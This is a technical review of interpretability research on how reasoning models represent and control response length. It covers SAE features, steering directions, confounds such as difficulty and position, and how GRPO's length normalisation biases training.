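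The confidence directions also come from a model's last layer, so the search for low entropy could have found directions that simply scale up all the token scores. That would have roughly the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Steps would open with "Wait" less often whenever "Wait" was a less likely choice, without any change in how the model assesses its reasoning. Repeating the steering with the normalisation factor fixed, or comparing it with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature, would test this.

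### Length and difficulty

Models tend to write more on harder problems. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that length alone predicts whether an answer on MATH-500 is wrong with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model. This AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Length was just as informative for two Gemma 3 models and for two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Zhang and colleagues also used MATH problems, so their long group probably contains many more hard problems and failed attempts than their short group.

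According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), hypothesis generation takes up a larger share of a MATH trace both when the problem is harder and when the trace is longer. A feature for hypothesis generation could therefore be mistaken for a length feature or a difficulty feature.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a simple method that would hold difficulty fixed. It measures the length of each response relative to correct responses to the same question:

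```
z = (length − mean length of correct responses) / standard deviation
```

If the correct responses to one question average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, a 5,000-token response scores +2. On a harder question with an average of 7,000 tokens and the same standard deviation, a response of that length scores −2. Measured this way, length made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length. This suggests much of the raw link between length and error comes from differences between questions.

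The same measure would let researchers compare features between unusually long and short responses to the same question. The lengths would differ less than in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, since few questions are likely to produce both a response under 1,000 tokens and one over 8,000. But any remaining difference in features could not be due to the question.

Response length can also affect measures that seem to be about reasoning. Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. The count predicted errors with an AUC of 0.807, but after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Longer responses have more room for hedging. Zhang and colleagues may have the reverse problem, because features that respond to hedging would be active somewhere in most long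 responses and could be mistaken for features of length.

### Format in high-reward and low-reward traces

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla and colleagues tested how far format could explain a separation between two groups of reasoning traces, sorted by reward rather than length. They took 1,000 "good" traces (reward of at least 2) and 1,000 "bad" ones (at most 0.5) from a public pool of reinforcement-learning outputs with rewards between −1 and 3. They ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its layer 22 activations.

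A subset of the features separated good traces from bad ones. To see whether this had much to do with reasoning, the team trained simple classifiers on the text alone, without any activations:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.60 |
| Length, closed reasoning block, boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Full text | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Full text without digits or format cues | 0.83 ± 0.02 |

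Good traces were much longer than bad ones, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453, but length alone predicted quality only weakly. Adding two format cues improved the prediction. Nearly all the good traces (99%) had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and all the good traces closed the reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the SAE's separation of good and bad traces mostly reflects whether a trace is a complete solution.

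Their table only partly supports this. The uncertainty on the 0.70 is so large that the true value could be close to chance or as high as 0.90. The full-text classifier also performed almost as well after the team removed the format cues, so it must have relied on something else, perhaps vocabulary or subject matter. It is safer to conclude that surface features of the text separate the groups without an SAE. That is still a problem for anyone who interprets such a separation as evidence about reasoning.

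Zhang and colleagues could run a similar check by testing whether a classifier can predict, from the text of a single step alone, whether it came from a long or a short response. If it predicts well, the SAE features might be responding to the same wording and layout. The activations come from newline tokens, so the researchers would also need to check whether long and short responses use line breaks differently.

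### Choosing features before scoring them

In the same study, the silhouette score depended heavily on the choice of features. With all 16,384 features, good and bad traces overlapped almost completely, and the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after the team kept only the features that individually separated the two classes and projected the traces onto a plane with UMAP.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure double dipping, or circular analysis, because the same data serve both to choose what to measure and to measure it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it back to the 1940s. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, simulates 160 samples, each with 20,000 purely random features, and divides them into two equal classes, so no classifier can truly do better than 50%. But selecting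 features whose class averages differ by more than 0.10 in the full data, before testing a classifier, produces an accuracy of 91%. Accuracy falls to between 45% and 56% when the features are selected from the training samples alone.

With 80 samples in each class, the difference between two class averages has a standard deviation of about 0.16 even when nothing distinguishes the classes. If differences in either direction count, roughly half the features pass the 0.10 cutoff by chance. Each favours one class only slightly. Thousands of them together can separate these particular samples very well, but would be useless on new ones.

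Selection does not fully explain the 0.79. Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with a public SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text. Its full set of features gave a silhouette score of 0.012, and no feature passed the cutoff individually. Even its 50 most different features scored only 0.02 after UMAP. The high score therefore depended on using an SAE trained on the traces, which the team attributes to overfitting. That is plausible, because this SAE was trained for only 500 steps with 16 examples each. If each example was one activation, it was trained on 8,000 activations, fewer than half the number of its features.

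The study is small and did not repeat its runs with different random seeds. It also lacks an SAE trained on unsorted traces of the same kind, so it can't show whether sorting by reward mattered or whether training on any similar mathematical text would have had the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues also choose features by their activity on the two groups before measuring how well those features separate. They trained their SAE on responses to MATH training problems and used samples from the same source for the length analysis. Unlike Nagilla and colleagues, they score decoder directions rather than responses, so the simulation does not apply directly.

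Selecting features by their activity on long or short responses could still favour clusters in their analysis. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors often point in similar directions, so the features most active on long responses will tend to point towards the average activation of those responses, and therefore in similar directions to one another. The same applies to short responses. Any two groups with clearly different averages might then produce two clusters, whether they differed in length, position or topic. If so, the clusters would add little to a difference of means.

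### Correcting activation paths for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, did not use SAEs, but they give the clearest example of a length correction that changes a conclusion. They treat a response as a path through activation space, with one point for every tenth token, and measure how direct the path is:

```
directness = distance from first point to last / total distance travelled
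```

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) is 7 long and ends 5 from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or 0.71. Longer paths are usually less direct, even if nothing else about them differs. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of moves, so directness is about 0.1 after 100 moves and 0.035 after 800.

To remove this effect, the team fitted a regression for each model and layer:

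```
directness = β₀ + β₁ log(length) + remainder
```

They then correlated the remainder with problem difficulty, estimated from the success rates of 32 models. The main comparison pairs six reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training, on 500 problems in each of three domains.

Before the correction, harder problems had less direct paths. For the reasoning models on competitive programming, the median correlation was −0.73. After the correction it was +0.41, so harder problems had more direct paths than their length would predict. The direction also tended to reverse in the other two domains, though less strongly in mathematics. These are the median correlations after correction:

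| Domain | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Boolean satisfiability problems ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Only programming shows a large difference between the two kinds of model. For reasoning models, the correlation was still +0.40 among correct answers alone, compared with +0.10 among wrong answers, so the difference does not come simply from harder problems having more wrong answers.

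The size of the effect depends on how one corrects for length. Replacing log(length) with one over the square root of length gave very similar results. But results from a log-log regression had a correlation of only −0.003 with those from the main correction, and results from comparing responses within bands of similar length had a correlation of −0.62 with them. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between the two kinds of model on programming problems varies in size but remains under all four methods.

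They consider a second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, more stable. Its median correlation with difficulty for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods. The last figure appears to come from the comparison within length bands, which requires the fewest assumptions about how length affects the path. The correlation almost disappears there, so the stronger correlations may largely reflect effects of length that the other methods did not remove. The team's checks show that the main correction leaves some length dependence in this measure.

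The mathematics result from Gjølbye and colleagues is the most relevant to the length clusters, since Zhang and colleagues also used mathematics problems. Gjølbye and colleagues found a strong raw link between path shape and difficulty, but it mostly vanished once they accounted for length. This does not show that the length clusters would vanish too, because Gjølbye and colleagues remove the effect of length, whereas Zhang and colleagues study it. To test the clusters, Zhang and colleagues would need to remove the effects of position and difficulty and check whether length still matters.

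### Controls for SAE length features

A decisive test would start with many responses to each question, perhaps 16 each to 500 questions. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could then fit a regression for each feature across all the steps:

```
activation = question effect + a·log(position) + b·(step length)
             + c·(format cues) + d·log(response length)
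```

The question effect is a separate constant for each question, which accounts for its difficulty and topic. The coefficient d measures whether a feature is more active in longer responses to the same question, at the same position and in steps of similar form. A regression can fail if it uses the wrong shape for a relationship, so the researchers should also compare steps directly within narrow bands of position.

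Researchers should choose the length features on one set of questions and measure the separation on another, using an SAE trained on neither. They would also need equal numbers of steps in each group, silhouette scores computed in the original space, and a chance baseline made by shuffling the length labels among whole responses to the same question.

Sun, Dong and colleagues used activations from the last steps of a solution to predict whether its answer would be correct, and the signal survived a control for length. Resampling the solutions to balance their lengths lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, to 0.847. The number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.649.

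If the length features differ only when early and late steps are pooled, position is the likely explanation. If they differ between questions but not between responses to the same question, difficulty or topic is more likely. The strongest evidence for the length view would be a difference within the first few hundred tokens of responses to the same question, where the steps look alike and the model has not yet written the text that will make one response longer.

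## Does a reasoning model set its length in advance?

If a model set its approximate reasoning length in advance, its activations would have to encode that length, and an SAE could learn features for it. The length clusters of Zhang and colleagues might then reflect a mechanism that controls length. Several studies have looked for such a mechanism without SAEs. They show that length is partly predictable before the first word of reasoning and that adding a direction to the activations can change it. Neither result establishes that the model plans its length, because a question's difficulty and the model's first few words also affect length.

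### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, make the most direct case that models plan the length of their reasoning. They gave math problems from the MATH dataset to reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the token that opens the reasoning, before the model had written anything else. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the number of reasoning tokens. On held-out problems, the predictions correlated with the true lengths at 0.84 in one model and above 0.8 in the others. Deeper layers gave better predictions.

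A model produces the same activation at that token every time it processes the same question, even though its sampled responses differ in length. The probe can therefore predict only a typical length for each question. It can't account for the difference between a 3,000-token response and a 6,000-token response to the same question.

Part of the typical length is also predictable without the model. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and compared it with simpler predictors on GSM8K:

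| Prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same length for every question | 58.7 |
| Length and vocabulary of the question's text | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same question | 34.8 |

The last row shows roughly the best any predictor could do from the question alone. The probe achieves about two-thirds of that possible improvement, and the question's text accounts for half of the probe's gain. Sheng and colleagues report no text baseline, so it is unclear how much the model's own estimate of the work ahead contributes to their 0.84.

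### A direction from easy to hard questions

To find out how a model might store the planned length, Sheng and colleagues averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for level 1:

```
r₂ = mean(level 2) − mean(level 1)
…
r₅ = mean(level 5) − mean(level 1)
```

The four vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99. They get longer as difficulty increases, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models use one direction, and that the distance along it encodes how much reasoning to do.

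The high cosine similarity is weaker evidence for a single direction than it looks, because all four difference vectors subtract the same level 1 average. Suppose that average is (0, 0) and the other four are (10, 0), (10, 0.5), (10, 1) and (10, 1.5). Every pair of difference vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or higher, yet each step from level 2 upwards is at right angles to the step from level 1 to level 2. The difference vectors in this example barely grow in magnitude, so the growth that Sheng and colleagues observed is better evidence than the cosine similarity. Comparing the steps between consecutive levels would have tested for a single direction directly.

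They then averaged the four vectors and added a multiple λ of the result to the activations during generation. On mathematics, negative values shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer hardly changed. Moderate positive values raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Results on other tasks were more mixed. The table covers GPQA Diamond and the code-execution part of LiveCodeBench, for three of the distilled Qwen models:

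| Model and task | Measure | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | Tokens | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
| | Accuracy | 5.7% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| 14B, GPQA | Tokens | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| | Accuracy | 15.4% | 23.2% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| 1.5B, code | Tokens | 1,972 | 3,113 | 4,682 | 7,121 | 10,482 |
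| | Accuracy | 26.3% | 18.3% | 8.7% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The 7B model behaves as the theory predicts, except that 5.7% is far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer at that dose. In the 14B model, steering in either direction shortens the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues discuss only the 1.5B model as an exception, and explain that when its responses become too long, it stops following its instructions or runs out of space for its output.

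A larger problem for the planning claim is that the experiment added the vector at every layer and every token, including throughout the reasoning. It therefore shows that the direction affects length while the model is writing. A test of planning would add the vector only to the question's tokens.

### The end-of-thinking token

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it writes an end-of-thinking token. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raises this token's score and positive steering lowers it. They found much smaller effects on randomly chosen tokens.

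Changing the score of the token that ends reasoning could control length without the model planning or representing a total length. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping at the end of each step, so it writes 100 steps on average. Lowering the token's score by 0.5 multiplies the odds of stopping by 0.61, which raises the average to about 164 steps.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the token's score results from planning rather than causing it, because changing the score alone works badly. When they doubled the score in the 7B model, reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 92% to 56%. The model had apparently moved its reasoning into the answer. Multiplying the score by 0.8 produced very long reasoning, two-token answers and no correct solutions.

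These results show that the direction does more than change one token's score. But multiplying the score is a crude comparison, because the effect depends on the score's size and reverses when the score is negative. A fairer comparison would add a small constant, matched to the change that steering causes.

### Difficulty or length?

The direction comes from difficulty labels, so it may represent difficulty, with longer reasoning as a consequence. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret the same kind of signal this way in *DyCon*. They trained a linear predictor on the activations at paragraph breaks to estimate how many reasoning tokens remained, on a logarithmic scale, and called the result the current difficulty. When the estimate was low, their system made words such as "wait" less likely. This shortened the 7B distilled Qwen model's responses to MATH-500 by 19%, while accuracy stayed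 at 92%. This result doesn't show whether the signal represents difficulty or remaining length.

Probes can also predict problem difficulty from the activations of models that don't reason at length. Gjølbye and colleagues trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. On programming problems, the probes predicted difficulty almost as well in models without reasoning training as in similar reasoning models. A difficulty signal before generation is therefore not a special mechanism for setting the length of reasoning.

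Research on predicting correctness shows how badly differences between questions can mislead. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a probe's AUC into two parts:

```
AUC = λ · (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) · (AUC between problems)
```

Here λ is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, in which both responses are to the same problem. With one response per problem, λ is zero, and the probe can score well just by detecting hard problems. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of reasoning. Its AUC was 0.849 across all responses but 0.496, about chance, among responses to the same problem.

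To separate length from difficulty, Merzouk and colleagues asked models to count up or down to a given number, which is easy at any length. They also trained probes to predict the number of tokens remaining at each point in a response. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 comparisons, so they had learned something about length beyond difficulty. But the advantage could be small. On Llama, the probe trained on reasoning problems had an average error of about 100 tokens on counting up, compared with 118 for the constant guess. Probes trained on counting did not beat the constant guess on ordinary questions in any of 22 attempts.

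Another way to hold the question fixed is to vary the model's effort setting. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At higher settings, response length followed human difficulty ratings more closely, while longer responses were less likely to be correct. Changing only the effort setting should move an activation along the direction found by Sheng and colleagues if that direction encodes length, but leave it roughly in place if it encodes difficulty.

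### A direction from long and short traces

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) sorted traces by length instead of using difficulty labels. They collected responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems from each of three distilled models, and kept traces over 1,000 tokens as the long group and those under 100 as the short group. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each trace and computed the difference between the two groups' means at each layer.

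Adding the resulting direction lengthened reasoning in all three models. On GSM8K, it raised the 8B Llama model's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the 1.5B Qwen model's by about the same amount. Subtracting the direction shortened reasoning and reduced accuracy in every model. Steering one layer at a time had the largest effect in the middle layers.

Sun, Yan and Weng next looked for the attention heads responsible for short reasoning. (An attention head is one of the parallel units through which a layer copies information between tokens.) They measured how far each head's average output on short traces pointed in the "short" direction, and selected the top 2%. They then changed each selected head's output matrix:

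```
W ← W(I − vvᵀ)
```

With v as the length direction scaled to length one, the edited heads can no longer write anything along it, towards either longer or shorter reasoning. The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points across the models and benchmarks, and these are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | MATH-500, before → after | Change in average reasoning length |
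|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 91.5% → 91.8% | +3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 87.3% → 87.6% | +3.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 82.2% → 82.7% | −6.7% |

The shortest responses changed more. In the Llama model, the shortest 5% of responses on MATH-500 averaged 160 tokens before the edit and 305 after, and their accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. The two groups may answer different questions, so the rise in accuracy may not be entirely due to longer reasoning.

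The edit hardly changed the average output length, which is surprising if these heads control length in general. They may instead make the model more likely to give a very brief, direct solution. The largest gain, 18 points for the 1.5B model on elementary mathematics, came at least partly from following the multiple-choice format better. The main results also don't include a comparison with editing randomly chosen heads, so they don't show how much of the effect is specific to the selected heads.

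This direction avoids the weakness of Sheng and colleagues' direction as evidence of advance planning, because it comes from actual length rather than difficulty. But its averages include text that the model had already written, so it could represent position or a style of working as easily as an intended length.

### Replacing a single token

GSM8K traces from these models often begin in one of two styles. Traces that open with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be long, and those that open with "To" or "First" tend to be short. In October 2026, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested whether this first token affects length by itself. They took the first 200 tokens of an existing trace, replaced only the first one, and let the model continue. The other 199 tokens stayed the same, as did the question. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens that followed:

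| Model and problems | Long opening kept | Replaced by "First" | Short opening kept | Replaced by "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3,343 | 2,234 | 266 | 2,260 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 2,796 | 1,859 | 240 | 1,104 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 3,101 | 2,339 | 278 | 1,992 |

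The model can still solve problems after the replacement. Accuracy fell by at most about three points on the shortened GSM8K continuations and rose by 8 to 13 points on the lengthened MATH-500 continuations with "Okay". The replacement shortened continuations much less on programming problems, by 5% to 13%.

The first token's influence is concentrated at a few later positions. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities after the openings "First" and "Okay", and found that the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the length gap between the two openings by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, although this covered more positions.

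These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed plan made when the model reads the question. The question was the same under both openings, so any plan stored there was the same too, yet one word changed the remaining length by a factor of two or more in most of the GSM8K comparisons. The question also affects length, since the 1.5B model wrote more than twice as much on MATH-500 as on GSM8K when long openings were kept in both cases. The results suggest that length depends on both the question and the model's early choices, and the model may keep referring back to those choices as it writes.

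The planning probe could also be predicting length partly by detecting whether the first word will be "Okay" or "To", since it uses the activation at the token that opens the reasoning, from which the model chooses that word. *LARFT* treats predictions at the first generated token as evidence of planning, but these could have the same explanation, because the activation at that position already contains information about which token it is.

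The steering results of Sheng and colleagues point weakly in the same direction. They list the effect of steering on four words that are common in long reasoning. At λ = −0.2, the value for "Alright" falls by 0.20, while that for "Wait" falls by less than 0.00000001. They describe these values as logits (raw token scores), but a change as small as the one for "Wait" makes them look more like probabilities measured at the start of the reasoning. If so, negative steering makes the model about 20 percentage points less likely to open with "Alright", which would itself shorten many traces. Repeating both the probe and the steering with every trace forced to open with "Okay" would show how much of the effect remains.

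Reasoning models may learn these early commitments from their training data. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied "forks in the road", where several continuations are possible and the training example gives no reason for the one it takes. On an artificial path-finding task, training made models highly confident in their first branch, whether or not it was right. In another experiment, they trained a model on problems with half the solutions in code and half in ordinary language. The model became confident in one style for each new question, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it relied on incidental cues. The choice between solving a problem directly and backtracking could work the same way. If so, a question would predict length mainly by predicting which style the model adopts.

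The predicted length also changes during a response. Merzouk and colleagues found that reading a new estimate from the activations at each token was usually more accurate than counting down from the estimate at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate of remaining tokens rose by an average of 73 when the model wrote "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The probe may simply have learned that "Wait" precedes more text. Even so, the signal looks more like an estimate updated during the response than a length fixed at the start.

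### When longer output means disruption

Researchers running steering and suppression experiments often treat longer reasoning as more reasoning, but Cheng and colleagues provide a good reason not to. They used their separate SAEs for the 7B distilled Qwen model's responses with and without reasoning to compare feature activity on three sets of competition problems of increasing difficulty.

Feature 4416, the strongest during reasoning, had nearly the same activation on easy (75.2), medium (72.8) and hard (73.9) problems. The direction found by Sheng and colleagues separates easy from hard questions, so this SAE feature is unlikely to correspond to that direction. The comparison is indirect, though, because Cheng and colleagues measured activity during the response, and at only one layer.

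Suppressing any of the three most active features lengthened the output, even though nothing suggests that the model needed to reason more:

| Feature suppressed | Change in output length | Change in word variety | Final answers still in the required box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | −63% | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −37% | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −42% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues take the fall in word variety as a sign of repetition, but their measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as any text gets longer. If the number of different words grows roughly with the square root of length, a text 5.5 times as long would score 58% lower without being unusually repetitive. The 63% fall for feature 28634 is only slightly larger than that, and the 37% fall for feature 4416 is smaller than expected. The missing answers are better evidence of disruption,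 because a model that writes five times as much and almost never presents an answer in the required form is probably failing to finish.

Sun, Dong and colleagues observed more directly how steering shifts from usefully controlling length to disrupting the response. They steered activations towards or away from the region associated with finishing a response. At low strengths, length changed smoothly and fewer than 1% of responses fell into loops. At higher strengths, the model began to repeat the same steps, so the extra tokens no longer advanced its reasoning. Sheng and colleagues found that, at the highest dose, the 1.5B model's code responses more than doubled in length while its accuracy fell from 8.7% to 0.8%.

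An SAE feature that lengthens responses when amplified is therefore not necessarily a length feature, and the same caution applies to length changes from steering reflection features. Researchers would need to report how many responses finished, how many looped and whether accuracy dropped, and compare the results with those from steering an unrelated feature by the same amount.

### Comparing length directions with SAE features

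No published study appears to have compared any of these length directions with the decoder directions of an SAE for a reasoning model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) came close when it changed the reasoning length of the 7B distilled Qwen model with a vector built from one long and one short example. The study's main method selects SAE features, but no public SAE for a reasoning model was available, so it left SAE-based control of reasoning length for future work.

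*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) identifies SAE features that activate when the model is told to answer in one, two or three sentences. Two of them, 9214 and 2967, appear at all three lengths, so they may respond to the presence of a length instruction rather than to the length it specifies. The experiment also covers only short answers of a requested length, not reasoning traces.

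The missing comparison is now feasible. Sheng and colleagues extracted length directions from the 8B distilled Llama model and the 1.5B distilled Qwen model, as did Sun, Yan and Weng. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE for the same Llama model, and Zhang and colleagues used the same Qwen model for their length clusters. The simplest test is the cosine similarity between a length direction and each decoder direction at the same layer. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, the best match between a random vector and 2,048 random directions would be about 0.09, so a similarity of 0.5 would be far above chance.

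A length direction might also be spread over several features. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, offers a method for this case. It searches for a small set of decoder directions whose weighted sum points the same way as a given vector:

```
v ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m,   with few non-zero c
```

Enough directions can rebuild almost any vector, so rebuilding the length direction should take fewer of them than rebuilding a difference of means between two random groups of questions. Researchers could then check whether the features chosen for the length direction are the ones that Zhang and colleagues found in long responses. They could also test whether amplifying only those features makes the model reason for longer and still finish with an answer.

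## Is the structure an inductive bias, and whose?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the length clusters that reasoning models have an implicit inductive bias, but they don't say where it comes from. An inductive bias belongs to a learner, and their experiment involves two learners, the language model and the SAE. The claim could mean at least three things, each with its own test.

Training might favour certain lengths and styles beyond what correct answers require. Researchers could test this by changing the training incentive while keeping the base model and questions the same, then checking whether response lengths and the length features change.

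Alternatively, the trained model might default to the same length and style regardless of what the problem needs. Strictly, this would not be an inductive bias, because the model is no longer learning. One could test for it by giving the model problems with short solutions and checking whether it still writes long traces with the same features active.

The SAE could also be imposing groups on activations that are not organised that way. If so, the groups should change when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed, size or sparsity penalty. These possibilities can overlap. For example, training could instil a default, and the SAE could make it look like two separate clusters.

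### How reinforcement learning can favour long wrong answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model related to R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that its reasoning was developing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this growth to a detail of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

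In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each token:

```
advantage        = (reward − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation)
weight per token = advantage / (number of tokens in the response)
```

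Suppose the model writes two right answers and two wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | +1 | 500 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | +1 | 2,000 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 500 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 2,000 | −0.0005 |

Training penalises each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as much as each token of the short one, so it favours long wrong answers over short ones. The preference reverses for right answers.

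The two effects cancel out here if the model's activations carry no information about whether its answer will be right. But the activations of reasoning models carry some early information about correctness, so a model could learn to keep writing when an attempt is going badly. Only wrong answers would then grow longer.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a corrected method that removes the division by length. Under both methods, responses at first grew longer as rewards rose. After rewards levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also substantially shorter than GRPO's. The incentive therefore affects length, though it does not explain all of the growth.

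The comparison changes two things at once, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. With eight responses per question, that division gives a question answered correctly once about 1.5 times the weight of a question answered correctly four times. Some of the difference in length could come from this change in weighting.

Other evidence suggests that the effect in GRPO is real but modest. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 GRPO training steps, right answers on 100 GSM8K problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance each other in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a related method. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than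 when it used right ones alone.

Question difficulty may add to the effect. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), harder training questions lead to more wrong responses, which increases length. This can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. With one right answer and three wrong ones, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the wrong answers together have no more weight than the right one.

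Open-source versions of PPO, an older method, have the same flaw. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five popular implementations that Liu and colleagues checked do. Many models could therefore have a length bias that their developers never chose.

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied a distilled model that learned by imitating R1's outputs, so a bias from reinforcement learning could have reached it only through those outputs. These training studies measured response length, not SAE features, so they show that training can favour certain lengths but not that it produces the length clusters.

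### Whether long reasoning is a default

The distilled models often write more than a problem needs. In the *Beyond the Opening* experiment, changing the first word of long GSM8K traces cut the remaining reasoning by half or more with little loss of accuracy. Much of that reasoning was evidently unnecessary for getting these answers right.

Reflection may be partly habitual too. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but responses with reflection are not necessarily more accurate. However, harder questions may prompt more reflection, which could hide a benefit.

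However, these models write more on harder problems, so the default is at most a tendency to write more than a problem needs. To connect this tendency to the length clusters, researchers would need to find that the long-response features are active in long answers to easy questions.

### Features before and after reasoning training

If reasoning training creates the structure, it should be missing from the base model. Three studies compare base models with their reasoning-trained versions, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

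Galichin and colleagues used a technique called stage-wise model diffing. They trained an SAE on the base model Llama-3.1-8B with general web text, then fine-tuned the SAE in stages, changing the language model, the text or both. They counted a feature from their original SAE as present at a given stage if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it:

| Activations used to train the SAE | Top 200 features by ReasonScore | 46 checked features |
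|---|---|---|
| Base model on general text | 6% | 0% |
| …then reasoning model on general text | 9% | 0% |
| …then base model on reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| …then base model on traces, then reasoning model on traces | 78% | 60% |
| …then reasoning model on general text, then on traces | 73% | 51% |

The features appear in large numbers only when the SAE is trained on the reasoning model's activations on reasoning traces. This is also some evidence that they do more than detect wording. The traces contain "wait" and "maybe" whichever model processes them, so an SAE for the base model should have been able to learn detectors for those words, yet it learned only 4% of the 46 features.

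The last two rows also show how much this method misses, since 40% to 49% of the features fail to appear even with the same model and the same kind of traces as the original SAE. Galichin and colleagues think this is probably because they fine-tuned an existing SAE instead of training a new one. They also acknowledge that the method could miss a feature if reasoning training rotated its direction.

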